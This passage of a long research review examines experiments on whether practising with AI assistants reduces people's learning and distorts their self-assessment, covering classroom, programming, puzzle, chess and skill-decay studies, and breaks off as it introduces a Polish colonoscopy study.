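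People who score lower after using AI may have learned less rather than lost a skill. Suppose two groups of trainees both start at 40 points out of 100. A week later, those who practised alone score 70 and those who practised with AI score 60. The AI group scores 14% lower, though both groups have improved. Deskilling would mean a drop from an earlier level, such as from 90 to 80. Most of the experiments so far last only minutes or weeks, so they resemble the trainees' case.

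Experimenters also tend to test people minutes after withdrawing the AI, so a low score may reflect annoyance or lack of effort as well as poorer learning. A second test a week later would help to distinguish these causes, but experimenters rarely give one.

Keeping the control group away from AI is difficult in practice. In the first pilot study for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found that 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In a second pilot, with stricter warnings, about 25% still did. Shen and Tamkin then switched to a recruitment platform where they could watch recordings of participants' screens. If members of a control group secretly practise with AI, the two groups become more alike, and the experiment will probably understate the effect of practising with AI.

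Controlled trials can measure whether people form new abilities, but even a well-run trial covers few people for a short time. Companies' usage data cover enormous numbers of people but record how they use the abilities they already have. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls this problem the "stock–formation gap". The paper adds that present evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale, and that the trials suggest what matters is how people divide the mental work with AI.

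### Practising mathematics with a chatbot

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. The researchers divided about fifty classes in grades nine to eleven into three groups. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics. In every session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised on set problems and then sat a closed-book exam, without laptops, on very similar problems.

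Only the practice period differed. The control classes had their textbooks and notes. A second group also had GPT Base, a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4 with an instruction to act as a tutor. The third group had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but was also given the correct solution, the mistakes that students commonly make, and an instruction to give hints without giving away the answer.

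An early version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that both chatbots greatly improved scores during practice. The control classes earned 28% of the available marks. GPT Base added about 14 percentage points (a 48% improvement) and GPT Tutor about 36 (127%). On the exam, the control classes earned 32% of the marks. Students who had practised with GPT Base scored 5.4 points lower, which is the 17% loss that press reports usually quote. Students who had practised with GPT Tutor scored 0.4 points lower, a difference that chance could easily produce. The margin of error for the GPT Tutor result runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 2, so the guided tutor may have done slight harm or slight good.

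The loss may have occurred because GPT Base taught students its own mistakes, or because students copied its answers and missed the practice. The message students sent GPT Base most often was a request for the answer. When the researchers sent that message ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, the chatbot was right only 51% of the time. During practice, students did much worse on the problems where it often made errors of logic, which suggests that many were copying. On the matching exam problems, how often the chatbot made those errors made no clear difference to students' scores. Bastani and colleagues conclude that the loss came mainly from students using the chatbot as a crutch.

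That conclusion is plausible, but their data don't establish it. Arithmetic errors may have lowered exam scores a little, and the estimates are imprecise. GPT Tutor was given the correct solutions and told to give hints, so its success doesn't show which of these protected the students. A later experiment with an assistant that already had the right answers is more informative on this point.

The students had a reason to try, since both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades. Staff in the room made sure that nobody opened other programs. Dolan (2026) notes in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* that the experiment covered one subject in one school, when chatbots were still new. Students who have since grown up with chatbots might use them more sensibly, or might use them to copy answers more efficiently.

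### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin studied adults learning a tool for their work, who might be expected to take more care than teenagers with a worksheet. They recruited 52 programmers, mostly freelance or professional developers, who wrote Python code at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for writing programs that do several things at once. Shen did the work on a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, and Tamkin works there.

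The programmers had 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio as fast as they could. All had instructions and web search, and half also had a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete, correct solution on request. Afterwards everyone took a 27-point quiz without AI. It tested whether they understood Trio's concepts and could read Trio code and find errors in it.

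The AI group scored 4.15 points lower than the control group, or about 15 percentage points. Anthropic's own summary gives a slightly larger gap, with averages of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the control group. A common measure of such differences is *Cohen's d*, the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual scores vary). Here d was 0.74, so the average AI user would have ranked at about the 23rd percentile of the control group. With only 26 people in each group, the true d could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3.

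The programmers with AI saved very little time, taking about 23 minutes compared with about 25 for the control group, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI helped people finish, since four of the 26 programmers without it ran out of time on the second task and nobody with it did. Typing long questions used up the time some users had saved. Several spent minutes on a single query, and at least one spent a total of 11 minutes on queries.

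The gap in scores was largest on the debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to the errors people ran into while working. The median programmer without AI hit three errors and had to work out how to fix them, whereas the median AI user hit one. The debugging gap is the most worrying detail in the experiment, because programmers need to be able to find faults in code to review what an AI system writes. The breakdown by question type was exploratory, though, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

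### Ten minutes of help with fractions

The programmers were learning something new, and the students in Turkey were reviewing topics from their mathematics course. In the preprint *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (April 2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues used tasks that most adults have already learned to do. They recruited 1,222 people in the United States online for three experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. Each experiment took participants about 13 to 15 minutes.

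In the first experiment, participants worked through 12 fraction problems of increasing difficulty, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. The AI group had an assistant running GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given it each problem and its solution, so participants could get the correct answer by typing one word. The researchers then removed the assistant and gave everyone the same three problems to do alone. Participants could skip any problem with a click, and their pay did not depend on their answers, so Liu and colleagues treat a skip as a sign that someone has stopped trying. The other two experiments added a short test at the start but otherwise followed the same plan.

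| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row overstates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass that filter by copying the AI's answers. The filter removed 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group, so the remaining controls were probably already better at fractions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this flaw. In their second experiment, they filtered participants by a test taken beforehand, and d fell from 0.45 to 0.20.

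The evidence on giving up is weaker than the evidence on accuracy. In the second fractions experiment, the difference in skipping could well be chance (p = 0.24). Skips also counted as wrong answers in that experiment, so the three extra points of skipping could account for up to half of the six-point gap in solved problems. The difference in skipping was clear in the reading experiment, but there the researchers also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip.

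People don't forget how to multiply fractions in ten minutes, so the AI group more likely did worse because they lacked recent practice or patience. The control group had just done a dozen problems by hand, including one of the three test problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, while the AI group had missed most of that warm-up. Liu and colleagues also suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels like more effort than before. The effect might be gone by the next morning, or might build up if people used AI every day. The researchers tested everyone immediately and acknowledge that they cannot tell which would happen.

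Bastani and colleagues left open whether the effect depends on the AI giving wrong answers, since GPT Base was wrong about half the time. Liu's assistant had the correct solutions, and participants still did worse after it was withdrawn, so wrong answers are not necessary for the effect.

### An experiment in which everyone improved

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) tested people both before and after the help, so it can show who learned and how much. The 124 participants solved puzzles that required putting six objects in order using five clues. They worked alone for about 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without help, then alone again.

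In the middle period, one group had no help. The other two groups could click a button to reveal the correct place of one object, chosen at random. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each click deducted 0.1 points in one of these groups and 0.18 in the other. The button was a simulation that always gave the right answer, so the experiment tests help on demand more than any real AI system.

All three groups got faster. By the last period, people with no help were correctly placing 1.95 more objects per minute, people with expensive help 1.66 more, and people with cheap help 1.32 more. This ordering is consistent with help displacing practice, but the statistical evidence is weak. The difference between cheap help and no help is significant only by a lenient standard, a one-sided test at the 10% level. At the end, the groups placed about the same number of objects correctly. The clearest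 difference was in time, with the cheap-help group taking 112 seconds per puzzle and the no-help group 92.

These people are the trainees who went from 40 to 60 while others went from 40 to 70. A manager who looked only at the final scores might report that the help had made people slower, when it had actually made them improve less.

### Whether it matters how people use the AI

People in the same AI group often used the AI very differently. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 AI users into six patterns of use.

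| How the programmer used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Started with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
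| Had the assistant find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, similar to the programmers who had no AI, while the 12 in the last three averaged about 33%. The slowest users also learned the least, because they kept sending broken code back to the assistant without finding out what was wrong with it. Typing the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to how much people learned.

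Liu and colleagues saw a similar split in their second experiment. Of the people with access to the assistant, 61% said they had used it mainly to get answers, and this group solved 65% of the test problems. Those who said they had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%. In the logic-puzzle experiment, Wu and colleagues measured the share of time on each puzzle that a person spent working alone before the first click. People who worked alone for longer improved more. Once Wu and colleagues accounted for this and for initial ability, the number of clicks no longer predicted improvement.

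Participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have differed from the others from the start, and their results don't establish that asking for hints keeps people from doing worse later. Liu's figures give good reason to suspect such differences. The 12% who had the assistant but reported never using it solved 89% of the test problems, 12 points more than the control group, although both groups had done almost the same thing, which was to solve the problems by themselves. The unused assistant can hardly explain that gap, so these people were probably more able or more determined, even though the short test beforehand had not detected it.

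The same may be true of the people who asked for hints. A programmer who wants to know why the code works will probably ask more conceptual questions and learn more, with or without AI. Comparing the whole groups is safer. If the people who never used the assistant were unaffected by it, the six-point gap between the full groups implies a loss of about seven points (6 ÷ 0.88) among those who did use it. Finding out how much of that loss hints would have prevented requires an experiment in which researchers decide who gets hints.

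### Remedies that researchers have tested

The test of GPT Tutor was partly such an experiment. Its students had no choice about receiving hints, and they avoided most of the loss that GPT Base caused. They scored more than twice as well in practice as students with textbooks, but did no better on the exam. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told Dolan that they had tested a single tool with fairly simple instructions, so a better tutor might achieve more.

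Other work suggests that hints can do more than prevent harm. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, randomly assigned 274 people to work on mathematics problems with no hints, hints written by human tutors, or hints written by ChatGPT. Only the people with ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than those with none. The difference between the two kinds of hint was not significant, so the study doesn't show that ChatGPT's were better. Providing prewritten hints is a much more limited use of AI than letting people question a chatbot freely, and it gives them less opportunity to avoid the work.

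Perhaps the most common advice is to attempt the task before getting help. This fits the logic-puzzle results, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect. KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* describes PS2 Pal, a tutor whose developers told it to keep its messages short, give away only one step at a time, and encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer. Because students got all these features together, their success doesn't show how much the first attempt contributed. A direct test would give everyone the same assistant but, for a randomly chosen half of them, lock it for the first few minutes of each problem.

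A chess experiment came closer to testing who should control the timing of AI help. *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, an INSEAD Knowledge article by one of the researchers, describes a 12-week training programme for over 200 chess students. All of them received AI tips at moments the system chose. Half, chosen at random, could also ask for help whenever they liked. Those students improved by 30%, while the others improved by 64%.

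Some of that difference may come from less practice. Students with the button played 24% fewer training games, and many said it made training less rewarding. But if improvement were proportional to games played, 24% fewer games would have reduced a 64% improvement to about 49%, not 30%. INSEAD Knowledge attributes the losses to requests for help on problems that were hard for the student but within reach. Help with very easy or very hard positions did little damage, presumably because students had little to learn from struggling with them.

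The students' requests rose from about 5 per game in the first week to 11 in the last. They already knew they were relying on the button too much, so a warning would have told them nothing new. Students who had put more hours into chess before the programme lost less, but stronger players did not fare better than beginners. Because both groups had AI tips, the experiment doesn't show whether either would have learned more with no AI at all. It does show that the choice of when help arrives can matter a great deal over months.

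Designers who can't choose the right moment for help could make it less tempting. Wu and colleagues tried charging for it. Participants who paid the higher price made about half as many requests (3.3 against 6.7 on average) and improved slightly more, but neither difference was well established. A system could also point out that a moment is important without saying what to do. INSEAD Knowledge recommends such "attention signals", and Wu and colleagues cite a chess study by Poulidis and colleagues in which the effects of AI depended on whether it prescribed a move or only directed the player's attention.

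AI can also help the teacher while students still do the work themselves. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested a system that gives human tutors suggestions during a lesson. Students whose tutors had the system were more likely to master the topic, and students of lower-rated tutors gained the most, 9 percentage points. Tutors with the system asked more probing questions and gave less generic praise. The students never used the AI, so they could not get answers from it. How the tutors themselves perform once the suggestions are withdrawn is a separate question, which the other experiments suggest is also worth testing.

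Shen and Tamkin mention the learning modes that companies now build into chatbots, which are meant to explain more and solve less, but they did not test these modes. A mode that users can switch off has the same weakness as the chess students' button, because the users who most need it may be the first to turn it off.

### How large the effects are

The results look less dramatic on a common scale than as percentages. The table gives the difference, in standard deviations, between the unaided performance of people who had AI and people who did not. The figures for Bastani and colleagues and for Wu and colleagues are calculated from their published averages, spreads and test statistics. The researchers reported the other figures themselves.

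| Experiment | AI system | Time with AI | Difference | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, free chatbot | GPT-4, autumn 2023 | Four class practice periods | −0.20 | Peer-reviewed journal, 2025 |
| Bastani and colleagues, guided tutor | GPT-4, autumn 2023 | Four class practice periods | −0.01 | Peer-reviewed journal, 2025 |
| Shen and Tamkin | GPT-4o | Up to 35 minutes | −0.74 | Preprint, 2026 |
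| Liu and colleagues, fractions, first | GPT-5 | About 10 minutes | −0.45 | Preprint, 2026 |
| Liu and colleagues, fractions, second | GPT-5 | About 10 minutes | −0.20 | Preprint, 2026 |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | GPT-5 | About 10 minutes | −0.42 | Preprint, 2026 |
| Wu and colleagues, cheap help | Simulated, always right | 20 minutes | −0.28 (in improvement) | Conference paper, 2026 |

The largest effect comes from the smallest experiment, a common pattern that usually suggests the next estimate will be lower. Shen and Tamkin's last pilot, with 20 people, had found an even larger effect (d = 1.7). The two largest experiments, the Turkish classrooms and the second fractions experiment, both found effects of about 0.20. At that size, the average AI user would rank at about the 42nd percentile of the control group. A teacher comparing two students would not notice the difference, but it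 could matter across a school system, especially if it accumulated. A ten-minute experiment can't show whether it does.

The two 0.20 results give no reason to think that these findings will go out of date as AI becomes more accurate. GPT-4 gave the students in Turkey a wrong answer about half the time, while GPT-5, which was given the solution, gave adults correct ones. The tasks and people also differed, so the match may be a coincidence. The 2026 meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* likewise found no significant difference between the effects of ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 on learning, or between short and long periods of use. Changes in how people use AI are more likely to matter. Shen and Tamkin expect larger losses from coding agents, which do the work with little human input, because writing a question for a chatbot at least makes the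 programmer think about the problem.

These experiments are at best indirect evidence about people who already have a skill. They support one step of the argument from practice, that AI help can displace the effort that builds ability. They don't show how fast an established ability fades, and a surgeon with twenty years' experience may have much more to fall back on than a student still learning the subject.

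An employer could test whether using AI changes how well staff work without it, and do so without denying anyone AI for long. For example, a company planning to give an AI assistant to 40 offices over two years could choose the order at random and have all its experienced staff do a short piece of work without AI every three months. Offices still waiting for the assistant would serve as the control group for those that had it. The staff would have to take the unaided test seriously, and the company would have to be willing to see the results.

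## Experiments on how well people judge their own performance

Regular unaided tests could show an employer whether people's skill had declined, but not whether they knew it. Someone who knows her skill has declined can practise, ask a colleague or stop approving work on her own. Theories of unnoticed decline depend on the assumption that people don't know, and psychologists have tested parts of it by asking people how well they did and comparing their answers with their scores.

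### Measuring self-assessment

The simplest measure of how well people judge their own performance is their estimated score minus their actual score. Someone who thinks she solved 16 problems out of 20, but solved 12, has overestimated by 4. Researchers can also ask how confident she is in each answer and compare her confidence on right and wrong answers. A person can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

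| | Confidence in the six right answers | Confidence in the four wrong answers | Average confidence | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Ben | 95% | 60% | 81% | 60% |

Ana's average confidence matches her score exactly, while Ben's is 21 points too high. But if a colleague has time to check four answers for each of them, Ben gets more of his mistakes caught. He hands over the four answers he is least sure of, which are exactly the four he got wrong. Ana has to pick four at random, and on average they include only 1.6 of her mistakes. The *Brier score* reflects both Ben's overconfidence and Ana's inability to tell which of her answers are wrong. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and Ben gets 0.15 to Ana's 0.24.

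It also matters which performance people are judging. Many experiments with AI have people judge how well they did with its help, but the worry about hidden decline is about how well they would do without it. A student who believes that he and a chatbot got 17 answers right isn't estimating how many he could get right alone.

### Planted wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which the person keeps thinking. In three preregistered experiments, they gave people seven problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first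 think it costs 10.

Participants with access to AI had a chat window running GPT-4o. For each problem, hidden instructions made the model give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. Participants could ignore the assistant and typed their own final answers.

The first experiment had 359 participants in a university laboratory, 121 of whom worked without AI. The others consulted the AI assistant on just over half the problems. When they did, they followed it 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong. People without AI solved 46% of the problems. People with AI solved 71% of the problems when the assistant was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong.

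The 80% figure probably overstates the AI's influence. The planted answer was a mistake that people often make on their own, and participants without AI got more than half the problems wrong. Some of those who followed the AI would have given the same wrong answer anyway, but Shaw and Nave count everyone who followed it as having surrendered. The 14-point drop in accuracy is a better measure of the harm. People consulted the assistant on 53% of these problems, so accuracy on those fell by about 27 points (14.3 ÷ 0.528), assuming the planted answers had no effect when people didn't consult it.

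Trusting the assistant was also fairly reasonable. Chatbots usually do well on short, familiar puzzles, and participants had no reason to expect one that was wrong half the time. An experiment with so many planted errors can show how people respond to wrong answers, but not how often they would get them in ordinary use.

After the seven problems, participants rated their overall confidence from 0 to 100. The average was 77.0 with AI and 65.3 without it. Participants who happened to get more problems with a wrong AI answer were not significantly less confident.

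However, people with AI also solved slightly more problems, so their self-assessment did not worsen by the full 11.7 points. The table compares confidence with accuracy in the first experiment and in the third, which asked for a confidence rating after every answer. The accuracy figures with AI assume the assistant was wrong on half the problems. The last column treats the ratings as percentages, which participants may not have intended.

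| | Average confidence | Share correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, no AI | 65 | 46% | 20 |
| First experiment, AI available | 77 | about 51% | about 26 |
| Third experiment, no AI | 78 | about 53% | about 25 |
| Third experiment, AI available | 82 | about 56% | about 26 |

People were overconfident with or without AI. Access to it increased their overconfidence by about 6 points in the first experiment and hardly at all in the third. The more serious problem was that their confidence didn't respond to the quality of the advice. In the third experiment, people with AI solved 74% of the problems when it was set to be right and 38% when it was set to be wrong, but they were about equally confident in both cases. In this respect, they were like Ana. Their confidence still carried some information, since among problems of the same kind, 10 more points of confidence went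 with 22% higher odds of being right. (The *odds* are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong.)

The third experiment also tested a remedy. Of 450 people recruited online, 238 learned after each answer whether it was correct, and earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct one. They rejected the AI's wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the control group, and followed its correct advice slightly more often.

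| | Control group | Incentives and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with no AI | 42% | 64% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 68.5% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 31% | 45.5% |

The improvement was largest on the problem that everyone had to solve without AI, so the money and feedback seem to have made people think harder in general. The difference between having a right and a wrong assistant shrank only from 38 points to 35.5. Because the same people got both the money and the feedback, the experiment can't show which one helped. People caught more of the AI's errors, but their reported confidence in their answers did not change reliably.

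*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which participants could decline to answer, which the Cognitive Reflection Test doesn't allow. With access to AI advice that was usually wrong, they almost stopped saying that they didn't know. In one comparison, their confidence was about two and a half times as high as without the advice. The paper suggests that a fluent answer lowers people's threshold for feeling they know enough to respond. Their reluctance to admit ignorance could matter more than a few points of extra confidence, because admitting it often leads people to look for a better source.

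### Estimates of score and speed

Tests with questions that are hard for both people and AI are closer to ordinary use than tests with planted errors. In *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser*, Daniela Fernandes and colleagues had 246 people use AI to solve 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test, the entrance exam for American law schools. Participants scored about three points higher than a comparison population, but overestimated their scores by about four points. People who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their scores less accurately.

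People overestimated what they achieved with AI, but this doesn't show that AI caused the error, since Shaw and Nave's participants were overconfident without it. The finding about AI literacy is a correlation, but it gives reason to doubt that teaching people how AI works will by itself make them better judges of their results. Perhaps knowing how a system works makes people feel in control of it but doesn't help them spot a flawed argument about a logic problem. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while those who did better on a short intelligence test followed them less often.

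Fernandes and colleagues also found that the Dunning–Kruger effect disappeared when people used AI. This effect is the tendency, seen in many tasks, for the weakest performers to overestimate themselves the most. *Skill and self-knowledge* cites a reasoning test on which the bottom quarter scored around the 12th percentile but on average ranked themselves at the 68th. Justin Kruger and David Dunning explained the overestimation by arguing that judging an answer takes the same abilities as producing it. If they were right, someone who lost a skill would also lose the ability to notice the loss.

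The pattern can also arise when people don't differ in self-knowledge. If every student in a class guesses that they are at the 65th percentile, the weakest overestimate the most and the strongest underestimate, simply because their scores differ. *Skill and self-knowledge* tested Kruger and Dunning's explanation with reasoning puzzles and rejected it. Weaker performers were appropriately less confident than stronger ones, though their confidence was a poorer guide to which of their answers were right. By analogy, a person whose skill fades may become less confident overall but also less able to tell which of her answers are wrong. But the experiment compared different people, so it can't establish what happens to one person over time.

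People can misjudge their speed as well as their accuracy. METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, tested this in a trial reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI, and for those they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had reduced their time by 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with AI.

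On these figures, a task that would take a programmer 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, and the programmer thought it took 80. This may be partly because each programmer did each task only once, with or without AI, and never saw how long the other way would have taken. Having the AI do some of the typing may also have made the work feel easier, and people can mistake easier work for faster work.

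The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. In February 2026, METR reported that AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but its new data were hard to interpret. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, notes that METR warned of selection effects and called its result for newly recruited developers "very weak evidence". Programmers who dislike working without AI may avoid a trial that sometimes forbids it, or withhold the tasks where it helps them most. The 2025 programmers' misjudgement is still informative because it shows that experienced people can misjudge even the direction of an effect on their own work.

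### Judging what one could do alone

Fewer experiments test how well people judge their unaided performance, and the results are mixed. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Turkish students who did worse on exams after practising with an unrestricted chatbot did not realize it. But when 704 people in Maier's own experiment practised fractions with or without a language-model assistant and then took a test alone, every group underestimated its scores on average, including the group with no AI. The groups did not differ significantly.

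This is evidence that using AI doesn't always make people overrate themselves. Fractions may be a special case, because many adults believe they are bad at mathematics, whereas an experienced doctor probably doesn't think she is bad at reading scans. The experiment was also too short for anyone to have lost much skill.

A person's results with AI are a poor guide to what she can do without it. In the logic-puzzle experiment, Wu and colleagues used a statistical model to predict each participant's final unaided performance from their performance in the middle period, when some had help available. The predictions were too high for people who had used the help and too low for people who hadn't. Wu and colleagues didn't ask participants to predict their own performance, but a worker who judged her skill by her results with AI would make the same kind of error, as the argument from practice assumes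 she does.

An AI's effect on people's confidence may also last after they stop using it. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a paper on how AI separates people's performance from their self-assessment, cites research in which people's confidence moved towards the level an AI displayed and stayed there after the AI was gone. If this also happens outside the laboratory, someone who works with a confident-sounding assistant could overrate herself when it is unavailable, even if her skill is unchanged.

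### Skills that fade and standards that shift

Two lines of research that did not involve AI bear on whether people notice slow changes in themselves. One is a working paper, *(Inaccurate) Beliefs about Skill Decay*, which Dinerstein (2025) describes in detail in *When AI Takes Over*. Online participants learned to translate Latin, predict what a piece of code would output, or trace a line using a mouse with reversed controls. They predicted their scores before retaking the test after a break of one, two or three weeks.

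Participants expected their skills to fade but underestimated how much. On average, they predicted 47% of the actual decline in Latin, 41% in coding and 72% in tracing. For example, a person whose Latin score fell from 80 to 60 would have expected a score of about 71 (80 − 0.47 × 20). The length of the break did not reliably affect the size of the error. In one experiment, older participants lost more skill over two weeks and were less aware of the loss.

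In a further experiment, participants made one prediction right after learning the task and another two weeks later, just before the second test. The later prediction was better but still underestimated the decline by 36%. In another experiment, people who predicted how much somebody else's skill would fade were much more accurate than people predicting their own, though still too optimistic. According to Dinerstein, this suggests that people partly flatter themselves and partly misunderstand how skills fade. It also suggests that someone returning to a task after a break should ask a colleague how rusty to expect to be.

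*Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, a review of research relevant to doctors, reports that people greatly underestimate how much they will forget, and that people who start with little knowledge also underestimate how much they can learn. Vanity alone can't explain both errors, but both would follow if people tended to expect their abilities to stay the same.

Dinerstein applies the skill-decay results to doctors who use AI. The comparison is reasonable but goes beyond the evidence, because the participants were beginners who stopped practising completely and knew when they had stopped. A doctor who gradually leaves more of the work to an AI may still do some of it herself, and has no clear stopping date.

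The other line of research concerns standards of judgement. In a 2018 paper in *Science*, David Levari and colleagues showed people a long series of dots ranging from very purple to very blue and asked whether each dot was blue. For some participants, the share of blue dots gradually fell from half to 6%. As blue dots became rare, these participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. This happened even when the researchers warned people about the change or paid them to stay consistent. Similar shifts occurred when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether proposed studies were unethical.

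These experiments show that people's standards can shift even when people try to keep them constant. If AI errors became rarer, a reviewer who behaved like Levari's participants would start flagging smaller flaws as errors, which is the opposite of the shift people worry about with AI.

Whether a reviewer behaved that way might depend on feedback. In 2021, Wanyi Lyu, Levari and colleagues repeated the dot task and found that the effect reversed when people learned after each dot whether they had been right. As blue dots became rare, people became less willing to call a doubtful dot blue, possibly because they kept hearing that "purple" was correct. This is closer to what a reviewer does when her catch rate falls. A reviewer who keeps learning that she was right to approve the AI's answers might relax in the same way. The result doesn't establish how a radiologist or a law clerk would behave,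 but it is a reason not to assume that more feedback always makes people more vigilant.

### Feedback as a remedy

*The unskilled-and-unaware problem and performance feedback* recounts how psychologists, long before chatbots, tested whether feedback could keep people from overestimating their own performance, often using general-knowledge quizzes and university exams. AI makes another kind of feedback possible because software can record how a person uses it.

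Maier and colleagues tested this in the fractions experiment. The assistant gave only guidance at first but would supply the full answer on request. Between problems, some participants saw a message that described how much help they had requested and what this implied about their skills, with a prompt to reflect on what they understood. The message roughly halved the odds that they would ask for full answers (odds ratio 0.47) and raised their odds of success on the unaided test by about half (odds ratio 1.51). At these ratios, a 40% chance of asking for the answer would fall to about 24%, and a 60% chance of solving a test problem would rise to about 69%.

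Maier and colleagues also tried rewarding participants with points. A right answer earned 10 points if the participant had used no more than general guidance, 5 after seeing an intermediate result, and 1 after requesting the full answer. They found no evidence that the reward changed anything. It may have been too small to make people work harder, so a larger one might still have an effect.

The message made people better at fractions, but their estimates of their own scores were not clearly different from other participants'. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, money and feedback similarly improved people's decisions without reliably changing their confidence. An employer who mainly wants good decisions may not mind this. But employees who behave well only while a message reminds them may return to their old habits when it stops, and neither experiment tested what happened then.

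Feedback on accuracy is not always available at work. A lawyer may not learn for months, if ever, that an AI-written clause was defective. Feedback on how much help people request is easier to provide because it doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, but it is less informative. A programmer may ask for help constantly on tasks that teach her nothing, or ask rarely but always when she would have learned the most on her own.

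### Misjudging a task and missing a decline

People can misjudge their score on every test they take and still notice that they are getting worse. Suppose Carla and David each take an unaided test twice, a year apart, and estimate their scores both times.

| | First score | First estimate | Second score | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 80 | 90 | 60 | 70 |
| David | 80 | 80 | 60 | 80 |

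Carla overestimates her score by 10 points each time but knows that it has fallen by 20. David estimates his score correctly at first but then doesn't notice any of the decline. An experimenter who tested them only on the first occasion would conclude that Carla was the worse judge of her own performance.

None of the AI experiments above can be used to distinguish a Carla from a David, because none followed the same people over months of work with AI while measuring both their unaided skill at a task and their own estimates of it. Shaw and Nave list repeated use over time as a topic for future research. The skill-decay experiments come closest, since they measured both skill and expectations over several weeks, but their participants had no AI and had stopped practising. Those experiments are the best evidence so far that people underestimate their own decline, although the participants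 did know that they had declined.

An employer who already tests staff regularly on work done without AI could fill much of this gap by asking them to estimate their scores before seeing the results. But people would then learn from the results about a decline they might otherwise have missed. To find out what people notice by themselves, researchers would have to withhold the scores from some of the staff until the end of the study. That might be acceptable for people who write marketing copy, but a hospital could hardly withhold a radiologist's score after it had fallen sharply.

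## Studies of professionals at work and surveys of users

Researchers can sometimes use existing hospital records to measure how well doctors perform without AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and removes growths that might turn into cancer, chiefly adenomas. The *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, is a common measure of quality because doctors with higher rates prevent more cancer.

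### The Polish colonoscopy study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used such records from four Polish centres. In November and December 2021, the centres introduced ENDO-AID, an image-recognition system from Olympus that marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen. As part of a larger trial, the system was on for randomly chosen days and off for the others, so the same doctors used AI regularly but still did many colonoscopies without it.

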